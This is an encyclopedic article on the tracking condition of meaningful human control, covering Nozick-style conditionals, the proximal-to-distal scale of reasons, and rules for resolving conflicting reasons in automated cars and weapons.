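# The tracking condition of meaningful human control and the scale of proximal and distal reasons

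## What the tracking condition requires

An automated system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The condition is part of a theory in the philosophy of technology about meaningful human control, the kind of human control over an automated system that keeps its risks acceptable and leaves people responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They had autonomous weapons in mind but also meant the theory to cover self-driving cars and other machines. They regard the tracking condition as necessary for meaningful human control and pair it with the tracing condition, which concerns what the people behind a system understand.

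The theory answers a problem with an older safeguard, which is to keep a person "in the loop". A military can put an operator at a weapon's controls whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on. The operator causes the launch but has too little information and too few options to decide anything. Similarly, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe a carmaker that knows the limits of its driving software and of human drivers, yet has drivers accept terms and conditions that make them answerable for accidents. When such a system does harm, as a Tesla did in a fatal crash in 2016, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible. In *Reasons for meaningful human control*, Veluwenkamp treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of the right kind of control. A government cannot close the gap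 by simply naming someone to take the blame, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A conviction without them would be unfair and hard to obtain.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners against autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British organisation Article 36, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control, and Article 36 (2015) insisted that this meant more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Others soon dropped the words about individual attacks, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in 2014, and the phrase came to mean control over weapons in general, over their critical functions or over each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross still used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement pressing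 states to act.

### Guidance control

To define meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the literature on free will, where philosophers have long asked when a person controls an ordinary action well enough to be responsible for it. They chose a compatibilist theory, which holds that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary physical and psychological causes. Someone who grounds responsibility in a special human power to escape such causes has some reason to think that responsibility disappears whenever a person hands a decision to a device. A compatibilist can examine the whole process that led to the action, including the device, and ask whether it had the right features.

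The tracking condition draws on the theory of responsibility in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their view, a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. This requires that the mechanism, the process that actually produces the action, responds to reasons and is her own.

The first part can fail, as when an agoraphobic sees from her window someone in the street whom she could rescue without serious risk. She accepts that she ought to go out, but her phobia keeps her inside. In the terms reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compatibilism*, her mechanism is receptive to the reason, since she recognises it, but not reactive, since she cannot bring herself to act on it.

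Fischer and Ravizza require a coherent pattern of responses to reasons, not perfect responsiveness. If perfect responsiveness were required, anyone who knowingly did wrong would lack control and escape blame. Suppose that Matilda is enjoying a waltz and would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum. Her responses form no intelligible pattern, so she lacks the right kind of mechanism. If she would stop for $1,000 or more, she may well have control, even if she would go on dancing after hearing that her mother was hurt.

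The second part, ownership, deals with manipulation. A person owns her mechanism when she sees, on proper evidence, that her choices affect the world and accepts, also on proper evidence, that others may judge her for the effects. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin still owns her mechanism, because she knows that she is relying on chance and cannot blame the coin. Brainwashing prevents ownership, even if the implanted values respond sensibly to reasons.

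Both parts of the test concern the mechanism because Fischer thinks a person can act freely even when he cannot do otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to, while a hidden figure stands ready to make him play if he wavers. Zappa cannot do otherwise, but he plays freely because the process that actually moves him would respond to a good reason to stop if nobody were waiting to interfere.

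Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drop the assumption that the mechanism lies inside one person's head and treat an automated device as part of the process through which people act. The "system" that must respond to reasons therefore includes the device, its users and designers, its physical surroundings, and the rules and institutions around it. If an automated car copes badly with cyclists, engineers can improve control over it by rewriting its software, but road planners can also do so by giving automated cars a separate lane. Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level only for a crew that knows about the error.

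### Nozick's conditionals

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control holds that if a mechanism reacts to even one reason to act otherwise, it has the general capacity to react to any reason it can recognise. Critics such as Michael McKenna doubt this, since a mechanism may react only to very strong reasons. The inference seems even weaker for machines, since a car that brakes for a lorry may not brake for a child. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid the inference by restating the demand for responsiveness to reasons in terms taken from a theory of knowledge.

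That theory is Robert Nozick's. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), which abridges part of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, he asks what knowledge requires beyond a true belief. Where a person S truly believes a proposition p, he adds two conditions:

- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

When both conditionals hold, the belief "tracks" the truth. They are subjunctive, meaning that they concern what would happen, and p being true and S believing it is not enough to make them true. Nozick suggests, without committing himself to the analysis, that they concern the situations closest to the actual one. A driver, Henry, looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché copies. His belief that he sees a barn is true, but he would have believed the same thing if he had been looking at a copy, so the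 first conditional fails. Copies in another country would not matter. The second conditional excludes a different kind of luck. Newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it, and one citizen happens to miss the denials that everyone else reads. His belief is still true, but he would have given it up if he had read the denials, so the second conditional fails.

### The double demand

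An automated system can take the place of the believer's method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let p be the proposition that children are present at a target, and suppose that a soldier uses a system M to find out:

- If p were false and the soldier used M to find out, M would not yield the belief that p.
- If p were true and the soldier used M to find out, M would yield the belief that p.

These conditionals concern only facts. A weapon could satisfy both, detect the children without error, and still fire. It would then resemble the agoraphobic, who recognises reasons but fails to act on them. The second half of the demand is therefore that the system must also track the relevant people's moral reasons and put them into effect, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons did. Suppose the figures at the target are instead young men carrying explosives, whom soldiers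 might in principle lawfully attack. The commanders' reasons change with the facts, and the system has to follow both changes. It would also have to follow a change in the reasons alone, for instance if a ceasefire began while the same men were still there.

In the 2018 definition, a system under meaningful human control must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software and machinery lie between people and the final effects. The machine does not need any moral understanding. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. Tracking therefore requires a system to ignore what is irrelevant as well as respond to what is relevant, and a failure to ignore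 what is irrelevant can go unnoticed for a long time.

The standard illustration is a program that tells wolves from huskies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it as classifying new pictures without fail while using only the snow in the background. In the actual experiment, however, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

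To track wolves, a classifier would have to satisfy three conditions:

- Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
- If it were shown a husky, in any of a great variety of settings, it would not answer "wolf".
- If it were shown a wolf, in any of a great variety of settings, it would answer "wolf".

The classifier fails the second condition because it would label a husky in snow as a wolf, and it fails the third because it would label a wolf on grass as a husky. Neither failure shows as long as wolves appear in snow and huskies appear elsewhere, since tracking snow then gives the right label for every picture.

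Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same pictures with an explanation of each answer. This time, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small, but the result gives a good reason for the words "demonstrably and verifiably". A run of correct answers is weak evidence of tracking, yet before seeing the explanations, more than a third of the students trusted the classifier despite two mistakes that pointed to the snow.

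### The tracing condition

The tracing condition, not the tracking condition, requires that someone understand the system. It adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap when programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' affair, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, even if nobody intends to misuse it.

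### What the 2018 account leaves open

The theory does not specify how reliably a system must respond. The conditionals sound absolute, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not want to exclude machine-learning systems, whose outputs are probabilistic. They say that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, and they give no figure. The theory also does not settle which situations count. Nozick looks only at nearby situations, whereas the wolf conditions are stricter and cover a great variety of them. The example of the separate lane for automated cars is less strict. A car that cannot deal with cyclists counts as under control there only because the lane makes meeting a cyclist a remote possibility, and remote situations no longer count. A designer who applied the condition would have to decide how remote a situation must be before it can be ignored. Mecacci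 and Santoni de Sio later eased the difficulty by treating tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent.

A system under meaningful human control may also serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the idea offers no safeguard against evil controllers. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons. This is sensible as an account of responsibility, since the commander is plainly to blame and there is no responsibility gap. It fits less well with the definition of the condition, which refers to *moral* reasons that are *relevant in the circumstances*. The wish for an unlawful advantage is hardly one of those. The example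 works only if "moral reasons" can mean whatever the person in charge is trying to achieve, but elsewhere they say that determining the relevant reasons means determining which norms and values a system ought to follow.

The main difficulty is deciding which reasons are "relevant". The definition requires only that the reasons belong to human beings. They may be an operator's, a designer's, a programmer's or a legislator's, so a system can be under control without always following its user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people must decide case by case whose reasons count, and which ones, based on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. They suggest that an automated car should obey all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. A care robot should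 respond more readily to a user's distress than a shop robot should. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a car meets it, because they disagree about what the car should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio feared that designers without a common framework would choose the reasons arbitrarily, so they proposed a proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour.

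## Listing the reasons and ranking them from proximal to distal

Checking whether a car responds to the relevant reasons requires a list of those reasons and a way to order them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed their method for dual-mode vehicles, which a person can drive by hand or leave to an automated system. They started with a description of driving that engineers and traffic psychologists already used.

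### Michon's three levels of driving

In 1985 John Michon divided the driver's work into three levels. At the strategic level, a driver plans the trip. At the tactical level, she carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking or giving way, and at the operational level, she steers, brakes and accelerates. Each level constrains the one below it. For example, her plan to go home determines which exit she takes, which in turn determines when she turns the wheel.

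Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this scheme to define a system as under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The definition suits partly automated cars because it allows software to take over the lower levels while the driver keeps the strategic one. They nevertheless find it "lowly demanding". Because of the "or", responding at one level is enough, so a driver who enters an address and falls asleep would still count as in control. The car goes where she planned, even if it does things on the way that she would never have accepted. The definition also applies to software as readily as to people, since a program has operational control of a car as long as the car does what the program commands. Only people can answer for harm, so a definition that doesn't distinguish them from software leaves room for a responsibility gap.

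Michon's levels also cover only the driver, whereas the tracking condition may require a car to respond to the reasons of designers, policymakers and society. Even a traffic light is relevant, because it reflects the intentions of the people who planned the road. To describe reasons beyond one driver's plans, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do.

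### Sources in the philosophy of action

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished between doing something intentionally (opening a door), the further intention with which a person does it (to steal), and merely intending to do something later. Intentions can therefore lie at different distances from an action. Michael Bratman added that intentions for the future usually belong to larger plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Alfred Mele called intentions for the present "proximal" and intentions for later "distal". Joseph Raz extended the range to rules and norms, which, like plans, give structure to more immediate intentions.

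Donald Davidson used the term "accordion effect" for the way an explanation of a single action can stretch to include more of the reasons behind it. Suppose a car steers right. Its driver may intend to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early so that she is rested the next day, and do well in her profession. Each of these intentions explains the same turn. Davidson was explaining people's own actions, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same structure to relate people's reasons to the behaviour of a system that includes both people and machines.

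### The proximity scale

The proximity scale is continuous, so a designer can divide it into as many classes as the case requires. The ranking only has to show which reasons lie closer to the behaviour than others.

A reason's position on the scale depends on how long before the action it comes and how complex it is. The intention to steer right comes just before the turn and usually cannot be broken down further. The plan to drive home comes earlier and can be broken down into taking a certain road, braking, steering right at the crossroads and accelerating again. A distal reason affects the car only through more proximal ones. The plan to drive home affects the steering through the intention to take a particular exit, and a law affects it by constraining what drivers plan and intend.

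A machine may carry out even the most proximal intention after a long delay. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds faithfully, but about 14 minutes later, to an operator on Earth who intends to steer it away from a crater. The delay does not change the scale, because it affects all the operator's reasons equally. Her plan for the day's route is still more distal than her intention to steer.

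Different stretches of the scale have different typical holders, as the example of the car steering right shows:

| Kind of reason | Michon's level | Example | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal intention | Operational | Steer right now | Driver |
| Intention to carry out a manoeuvre | Tactical | Leave the highway | Driver |
| Plan | Strategic | Get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Law or norm | None | Follow the rules for leaving a highway | Government |
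| Value | None | Protect people on the road | Society |

Identifying who holds each reason helps a designer see who could control the car and what it would take to put them in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies the scale in this way to partly automated driving, where a system may, depending on its design, respond more to the driver's proximal reasons or to the distal reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation.

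Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio never fully define the scale, and that time and complexity can rank the same reasons differently. A rule that cars must stop at a red light is about as simple as an intention to brake, yet a legislature made it long before any particular trip. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, worries that giving every reason a "proximity value" may require a common unit of measurement that does not exist. A ranking by distance needs no such unit, though the lack of one would be a serious problem if the value measured how much a reason matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is mainly relative.

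Passengers also pose a difficulty. Someone who takes a train or a taxi plans to arrive at a certain time but forms no intentions about speed or lanes. In a highly automated car, this may be true of everyone on board. If nobody intends to brake, it is unclear how a passenger's plan can work through a proximal intention. The scale can handle this case only if some proximal reasons are not intentions. For example, the fact that a lorry is crossing the road is a reason to brake whether or not anyone has noticed it.

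### Tracking by degrees

Once tracking is treated as a matter of degree rather than a necessary condition that a system either meets or fails, designers can try to increase it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes a system as having a higher "tracking value" when it responds better to its controllers' reasons.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, quantified the idea for a car that comes up behind a cyclist. In their model, the policymaker wants the car to obey the lane rules, the cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. Each has a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the centre line, and it falls exponentially as the car moves into the oncoming lane. The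 researchers also set a minimum for each score. The scores make failures easy to locate, but they measure agreement with a simple model of each person, which leaves out, for example, a driver who would rather wait than frighten a cyclist.

### Motivating and normative reasons

The scale ranks reasons but does not determine which ones belong on the list. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree. They also use the word "reason" loosely, with examples that include intentions, plans, goals, norms and values. Kozlovski defends this looseness, arguing that it lets designers include whatever matters for a particular system. Veluwenkamp argues that, strictly speaking, none of these things is a reason.

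The fact that the road home leads off to the right, for example, counts in favour of steering right, but an intention to steer right does not itself do so. People form intentions that do not serve their goals, and plans that conflict with the reasons they have, so a designer needs to know which of these the car should follow.

Veluwenkamp distinguishes between motivating reasons, for which a person acts, and normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action. Davidson's influential account treats a motivating reason as a belief paired with a desire, while the dominant view of normative reasons is that they are facts. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she expects rain and wants to stay dry, that belief and desire are her motivating reason, but she has no normative reason to take it if it is not going to rain.

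Motivating and normative reasons both occur at every level of the scale. A driver may steer right because she believes this is her exit (a proximal motivating reason) and because she believes the turn will ultimately help her do well in her profession (a distal one). If either belief is false, the corresponding normative reason is missing. Veluwenkamp therefore keeps the scale but wants designers to place normative reasons on it, from the most proximal to the most distal.

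Veluwenkamp starts from guidance control, the theory of individual responsibility on which the tracking condition draws. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. She lacks control because she cannot respond to her normative reasons to stop, such as the better life she would have. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would have it, and so would someone acting under hypnosis. Veluwenkamp concludes that a theory of meaningful human control cannot rely on guidance control for its plausibility if it requires machines to track motivating reasons.

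Philosophers called reason internalists deny that the two kinds of reasons are so separate, because they think a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that some internalists mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so a system should still not track her actual ones. Against internalists who mean her actual motivations, he claims only to have shown that the theory makes an assumption about reasons.

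Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, adopted the normative reading when they compiled a list for automated cars. They asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. From the answers they derived 13 categories of reasons, which they arranged on Michon's three levels and an added normative level, and linked to the roles of the people concerned. This is a practical way to draw up a list, but it records expert opinion, and if normative reasons are facts, the experts may be wrong about them. The researchers also found their first participants through their own professional networks, so a different group might have produced a different list.

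### The gambler and the commander

Kozlovski doubts that a car should track normative reasons alone. Suppose a passenger wants his car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. A car that tracked only normative reasons would refuse, which seems sensible. But if a gambling addict told the same car to take him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund, it might also refuse, because the decision is terrible. Kozlovski suggests that refusal seems inappropriate in this case.

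The car itself would crush the flowers, whereas the gambler does the damage after he gets out. This explains the difference better than harm to others does, since the child stands to lose more than the neighbour. Kozlovski discusses a remedy that fits this explanation, the "moral operational design domain" proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. An operational design domain states the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, and a moral one would add explicit moral limits. It could keep the car off lawns except in emergencies and exclude the passenger's choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

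Veluwenkamp's account can partly accommodate the gambler. An adult's choice of where to go is itself a reason to take him there, so a complete list of normative reasons would include it. The car could then respond to the gambler's wish without treating every wish as a good reason. But someone would have to judge in advance how much respect a bad choice deserves, and people who agree that cars should track normative reasons may disagree about that.

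Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a controlled system may pursue bad goals, and they count a weapon as tracking the reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it in an unlawful attack. But on the normative reading, the weapon seems to fail the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons and does not respond to the reasons against the attack.

Guidance control could reconcile the two positions. People who knowingly do wrong can still have control if they can respond to reasons against what they do. The system includes the commander, who could have recognised that the attack was unlawful and called it off. The system as a whole may therefore be able to respond to normative reasons, even though it did not do so this time. This preserves the verdict that she is responsible, but it makes the test too easy to be of much use to a designer. Almost any weapon would pass, because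 its user could have decided not to use it.

### Whether reasons can show who is responsible

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns reasons that are the same for everyone, which philosophers call agent-neutral. It has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
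3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

He concludes that the theory is incompatible with any view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The demand to identify someone responsible comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow argued that a war is just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Veluwenkamp infers that someone must be responsible and that others must be able to find out who it is. Suppose a weapon counted as under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. The aim would be admirable, but the definition would not help anyone identify the person responsible for an unjust killing.

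Veluwenkamp cites the theory's supporters on the role of tracking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying who holds the reasons helps determine who is in control of a system. Calvert and colleagues, writing about truck platoons in 2018, made drivers' responsibility depend on how fully the vehicle responds to their intentions.

The remaining premise uses a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced. If a woman has a reason to visit someone because that person is *her* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If her reason is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and she has an equally strong reason to visit anyone else whom it would make as happy. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On this view, if braking would prevent an injury, a car's operator and its designer both have a normative reason for the car to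 brake. The operator has no normative reasons that the designer lacks, so the car's responsiveness to such reasons cannot show which of them is responsible. Motivating reasons do not raise this problem, because each is a state of a particular person's mind.

The tracking condition concerns reasons for the car to behave in one way or another, and the operator and the designer share these reasons. A utilitarian might object that the two face different choices, since the operator ought to brake while the designer ought to have written better software. That is true, but the difference concerns their own actions rather than the car's behavior.

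Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- **Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral.** This would put the theory in conflict with classical utilitarianism and many other forms of consequentialism.
- **Track motivating reasons instead.** The theory could then no longer draw support from accounts of individual responsibility and would need another justification.
- **Leave responsibility to the tracing condition.** Tracking would require only that the system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, whoever's reasons they are.

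He prefers to leave responsibility to tracing. This fits the commander's case well, since she understood both the weapon and her own position. But a list of reasons and their holders would then no longer show who is responsible. The theory would also lose its ability to connect a person to a system's action without requiring a direct causal link, a feature that Veluwenkamp himself finds attractive.

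Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that the reasons are normative but try to preserve the connection between tracking and responsibility. They discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks for someone, such as managing her correspondence. The person in charge sets out in advance the distal reasons the agent must follow, and many of these come from her roles. For example, the head of a research group has to protect unpublished work as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. Everyone may have some ultimate reason to respect confidentiality, but this agent's instructions include the norm because of her position. Baum and colleagues conclude that the reasons are "agent-relative by construction" and that tracking them can therefore show that she is responsible.

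This reply relies mostly on her role as the students' supervisor. Anyone who knows she has that role can tell that she must answer for their neglect, whether or not the agent tracks her reasons. A utilitarian could agree, treating roles as a useful way of dividing up tasks that everyone has reason to see done. The reply therefore shows how tracking and responsibility can point to the same person, but not that tracking identifies her.

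Baum and colleagues restrict the reply to cases where the reasons belong to someone with a definite role. Their analysis covers one person supervising one or more AI agents. It does not cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or an institution in charge. On the road, the reply works best for a driver, whose role includes guarding against collisions and so gives her a reason to make sure the lane is clear before the car steers right. Reasons at the distal end of the scale typically belong to governments and societies, and the reply does not cover a car that must respond to its driver, its manufacturer and a legislature.

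## Deciding which reason prevails in a conflict

A designer who has ranked the reasons still has to settle what the car does when two of them conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a procedure for a highly automated car, made up of two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Of the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

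Under the first rule, any distal reason can override the reasons closer to the action. The second rule keeps control as close to the driver as the first allows. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rules as one possible policy, which favours safety and public regulation over the driver's freedom, and illustrate it with two stories.

### Lucy and John

Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. She is wary of technology, so she steers by hand although her car could drive itself. A wrecked car lies in her lane and she has not seen it. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck. Her reasons, from the most proximal to the most distal, are:

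- to keep driving straight ahead;
- to get home safely.

The two reasons agree until she nears the wreck. Rule 1 allows both, rule 2 selects the more proximal one, and the car goes where she steers. At the wreck, driving straight ahead would defeat her plan, so rule 1 excludes it. Only the plan remains, so the car follows it and swerves.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that the automated system might have driven more safely than Lucy. In their view, this matters only if a more distal reason, such as a regulation against manual driving, conflicts with her wish to steer. But her own plan was to get home *safely*, and driving by hand in fog put that plan at some risk. The rules allow no degrees of conflict, so a designer must decide how much risk to a plan counts as a conflict with it.

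John reaches the same spot with the automated system on and jazz playing. He knows that he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired and does not feel like it. When the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The wheel spins loose and the pedals stop working. The car pulls over with its hazard lights on and places an emergency call, while a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. His case involves three reasons:

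- to accelerate past the accident;
- to go home without stopping;
- to fulfil the legal duty to help the victims.

The duty conflicts with both of the others, so rule 1 excludes them. Rule 2 then has only the duty to select.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars that enforce duties of rescue. A policy that favoured drivers would put some proximal reasons ahead of distal ones, and John could then drive home. But reversing the whole order would be a mistake, because Lucy's intention to drive straight ahead would outrank her plan and the car would hit the wreck. A sensible policy of this kind might give priority only to choices that drivers make knowing the relevant facts. John knew about the accident and Lucy did not, but the proximity scale does not include that difference.

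### A case with three reasons

The rules can also fail by their own standards. In a case constructed for this reference, a driver comes to a fork in the road. She feels like turning left to visit a friend (A), but she still plans to go home by the right-hand road (B), which the authorities have closed (C). A is the most proximal reason and C the most distal. The left-hand road is open, so A and C do not conflict.

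| Reason | The two rules | Working down from the most distal |
|---|---|---|
| A: turn left to the friend's house | Excluded, because it conflicts with B | Kept, because it fits C |
| B: go home by the right-hand road | Excluded, because it conflicts with C | Excluded, because it conflicts with C |
| C: stay off the closed road | Kept | Kept |
| Result | Do not turn right | Turn left |

Under the two rules, B blocks A even though C has already ruled out B. The only surviving reason is the closure, which determines where the car should not go but not where it should go. Yet the driver wants to turn left, and no surviving reason counts against that.

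She may have changed her mind, in which case B is no longer among her reasons and her case is settled. But the same pattern can arise between people. Suppose A is a passenger's wish, B is a taxi company's routing instruction and C is the closure. The passenger cannot cancel the company's instruction by wanting something else.

The repair is for the car to consider the reasons in order, from the most distal to the most proximal. It keeps a reason if at least one available course of action would satisfy that reason and every reason already kept. A dropped reason can no longer rule out another. At the fork, the car keeps C, drops B and keeps A.

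The repaired procedure gives the same verdicts on Lucy and John as the original. It also addresses a weakness in the original treatment of John, whose plan conflicts with his duty only if he plans to go home *without stopping*. If he only plans to get home that night, he can help first and then drive on. Under the original procedure, rule 1 then allows both the plan and the duty, and rule 2 selects the plan because it is more proximal, so the car has no instruction to stop. The repaired procedure keeps both, so the car stops before taking him home.

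The car must check each reason against all the kept reasons together, not one at a time. Suppose a driver wants to stop for coffee, plans to arrive by nine and has to obey the speed limit. She can do any two of these but not all three. If the car checked only pairs, it would find no conflict and be left with an impossible task. When it checks all three together, it keeps the speed limit and the arrival time and drops the coffee stop.

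The procedure still has two problems. First, it needs a strict order of reasons, but a driver's intention to overtake and a cyclist's intention to move out may be equally close to what the car does next, in which case the one the car processes first prevails. Second, one minor distal reason can still veto any number of important proximal ones, which is acceptable only if more distal reasons have more authority.

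### Whether distance gives a reason authority

There is some case for letting a person's plans govern her momentary intentions. Michael Bratman, whose work the scale draws on, held that plans resist reconsideration and that people face pressure to keep their other intentions consistent with them. A car that overrides Lucy's steering to get her home safely therefore serves her own purposes.

This does not explain why John's car should put a law ahead of his plans. If the law should prevail there, the better explanation is that accident victims have a claim to help and that a legislature is entitled to enforce that claim. Neither reason depends on how long before the trip the legislature passed the law or how general the law is.

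Even within one person, the more distal reason can be the worse one. Suppose Kozlovski's gambling addict is halfway to the casino when he feels a pang of conscience and wants to turn back, but has not yet abandoned his plan to go. His wish to turn back is the more proximal reason, and it conflicts with the plan. Unless a still more distal reason excludes the plan, the plan prevails under both the original rules and the repaired procedure.

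Expert interviews by Suryana and colleagues give some evidence of how people rank such reasons in practice. The researchers showed the experts a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the oncoming lane, which is empty.

The only expert with a background in the law on automated vehicles was also the only one to say outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, arguing that waiting would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and stress a cyclist with a car close behind. Across the interviews, the experts treated safety as non-negotiable but obedience to the law as conditional. Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies of reasons would be hard to build into a car and that designers need something more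 flexible.

This pattern is partly compatible with the scale. Safety is a value, and values are more distal than laws, so a car that breaks a traffic rule to protect someone follows the more distal reason. But the passenger's comfort and punctuality are more proximal than the law, and the experts also counted them as reasons to overtake. Safety was a reason both for staying behind, which one expert thought would avoid a risky manoeuvre, and for overtaking, which another thought would avoid the dangers of disrupted traffic. Designers who agree that safety comes first may therefore still disagree about what the car should do.

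This evidence is limited because the researchers asked what the road users *would* do. Only some experts volunteered what the car *should* do, so the single vote for staying behind doesn't show how many of them would favour it. Some experts also had different laws in mind. One said that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour, which would remove the conflict.

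Later work from the same research community in Delft moves away from a fixed order. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote with colleagues, keeps the scale as a way to relate people and their reasons to a car's behaviour, but leaves the choice of relevant reasons to a process of social decision-making that should not be standardised once and for all. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, describes human reasons as dependent on context and often present at several levels at once, and scores a car's possible trajectories against those reasons. On this view, the scale helps designers identify the parties to a conflict, but designers need other grounds for choosing between those parties.

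### Whether a machine can recognise reasons

Any procedure for deciding which reason prevails requires something to detect the reasons and notice when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that this requires an understanding of meaning that machines may not have in the near future. They reply that the objection confuses the device with the wider system, in which people can recognise the reasons and conflicts, or designers can build the right response into the technology beforehand.

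The reply works well for the closed road. Officials recognise the reason for the closure, and the car needs only a barrier it can detect or an up-to-date map. Lucy's car does not need to understand her plan either, because its designers can assume that drivers do not want to hit wrecks and can program it to avoid obstacles.

John's case is harder because his duty to stop may depend on whether anyone is hurt and whether help has already arrived, which no designer can know in advance. The car or a person, perhaps in a remote control centre, must judge the scene within seconds. The reply therefore shows that a system can track reasons without a machine that understands them, but only where someone has anticipated the conflict or has time to deal with it. Even a machine that recognised every reason perfectly would need some basis for choosing between them.

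### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that sometimes there is no basis for deciding which reason prevails. He starts from the view that a rational choice depends on the relative strength of the reasons for each option. If one option is better, a person should choose it, and if two are equally good, she may pick at random. In a case of reasons underdetermination, the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good.

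His main example comes from Joseph Raz. Someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and neither is better than the other. It would be odd to call them exactly equal, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should tip the balance, and for many people it would not. Restricting the list to reasons that really count, as *Reasons for meaningful human control* proposes, does not help, because there are good reasons for each career.

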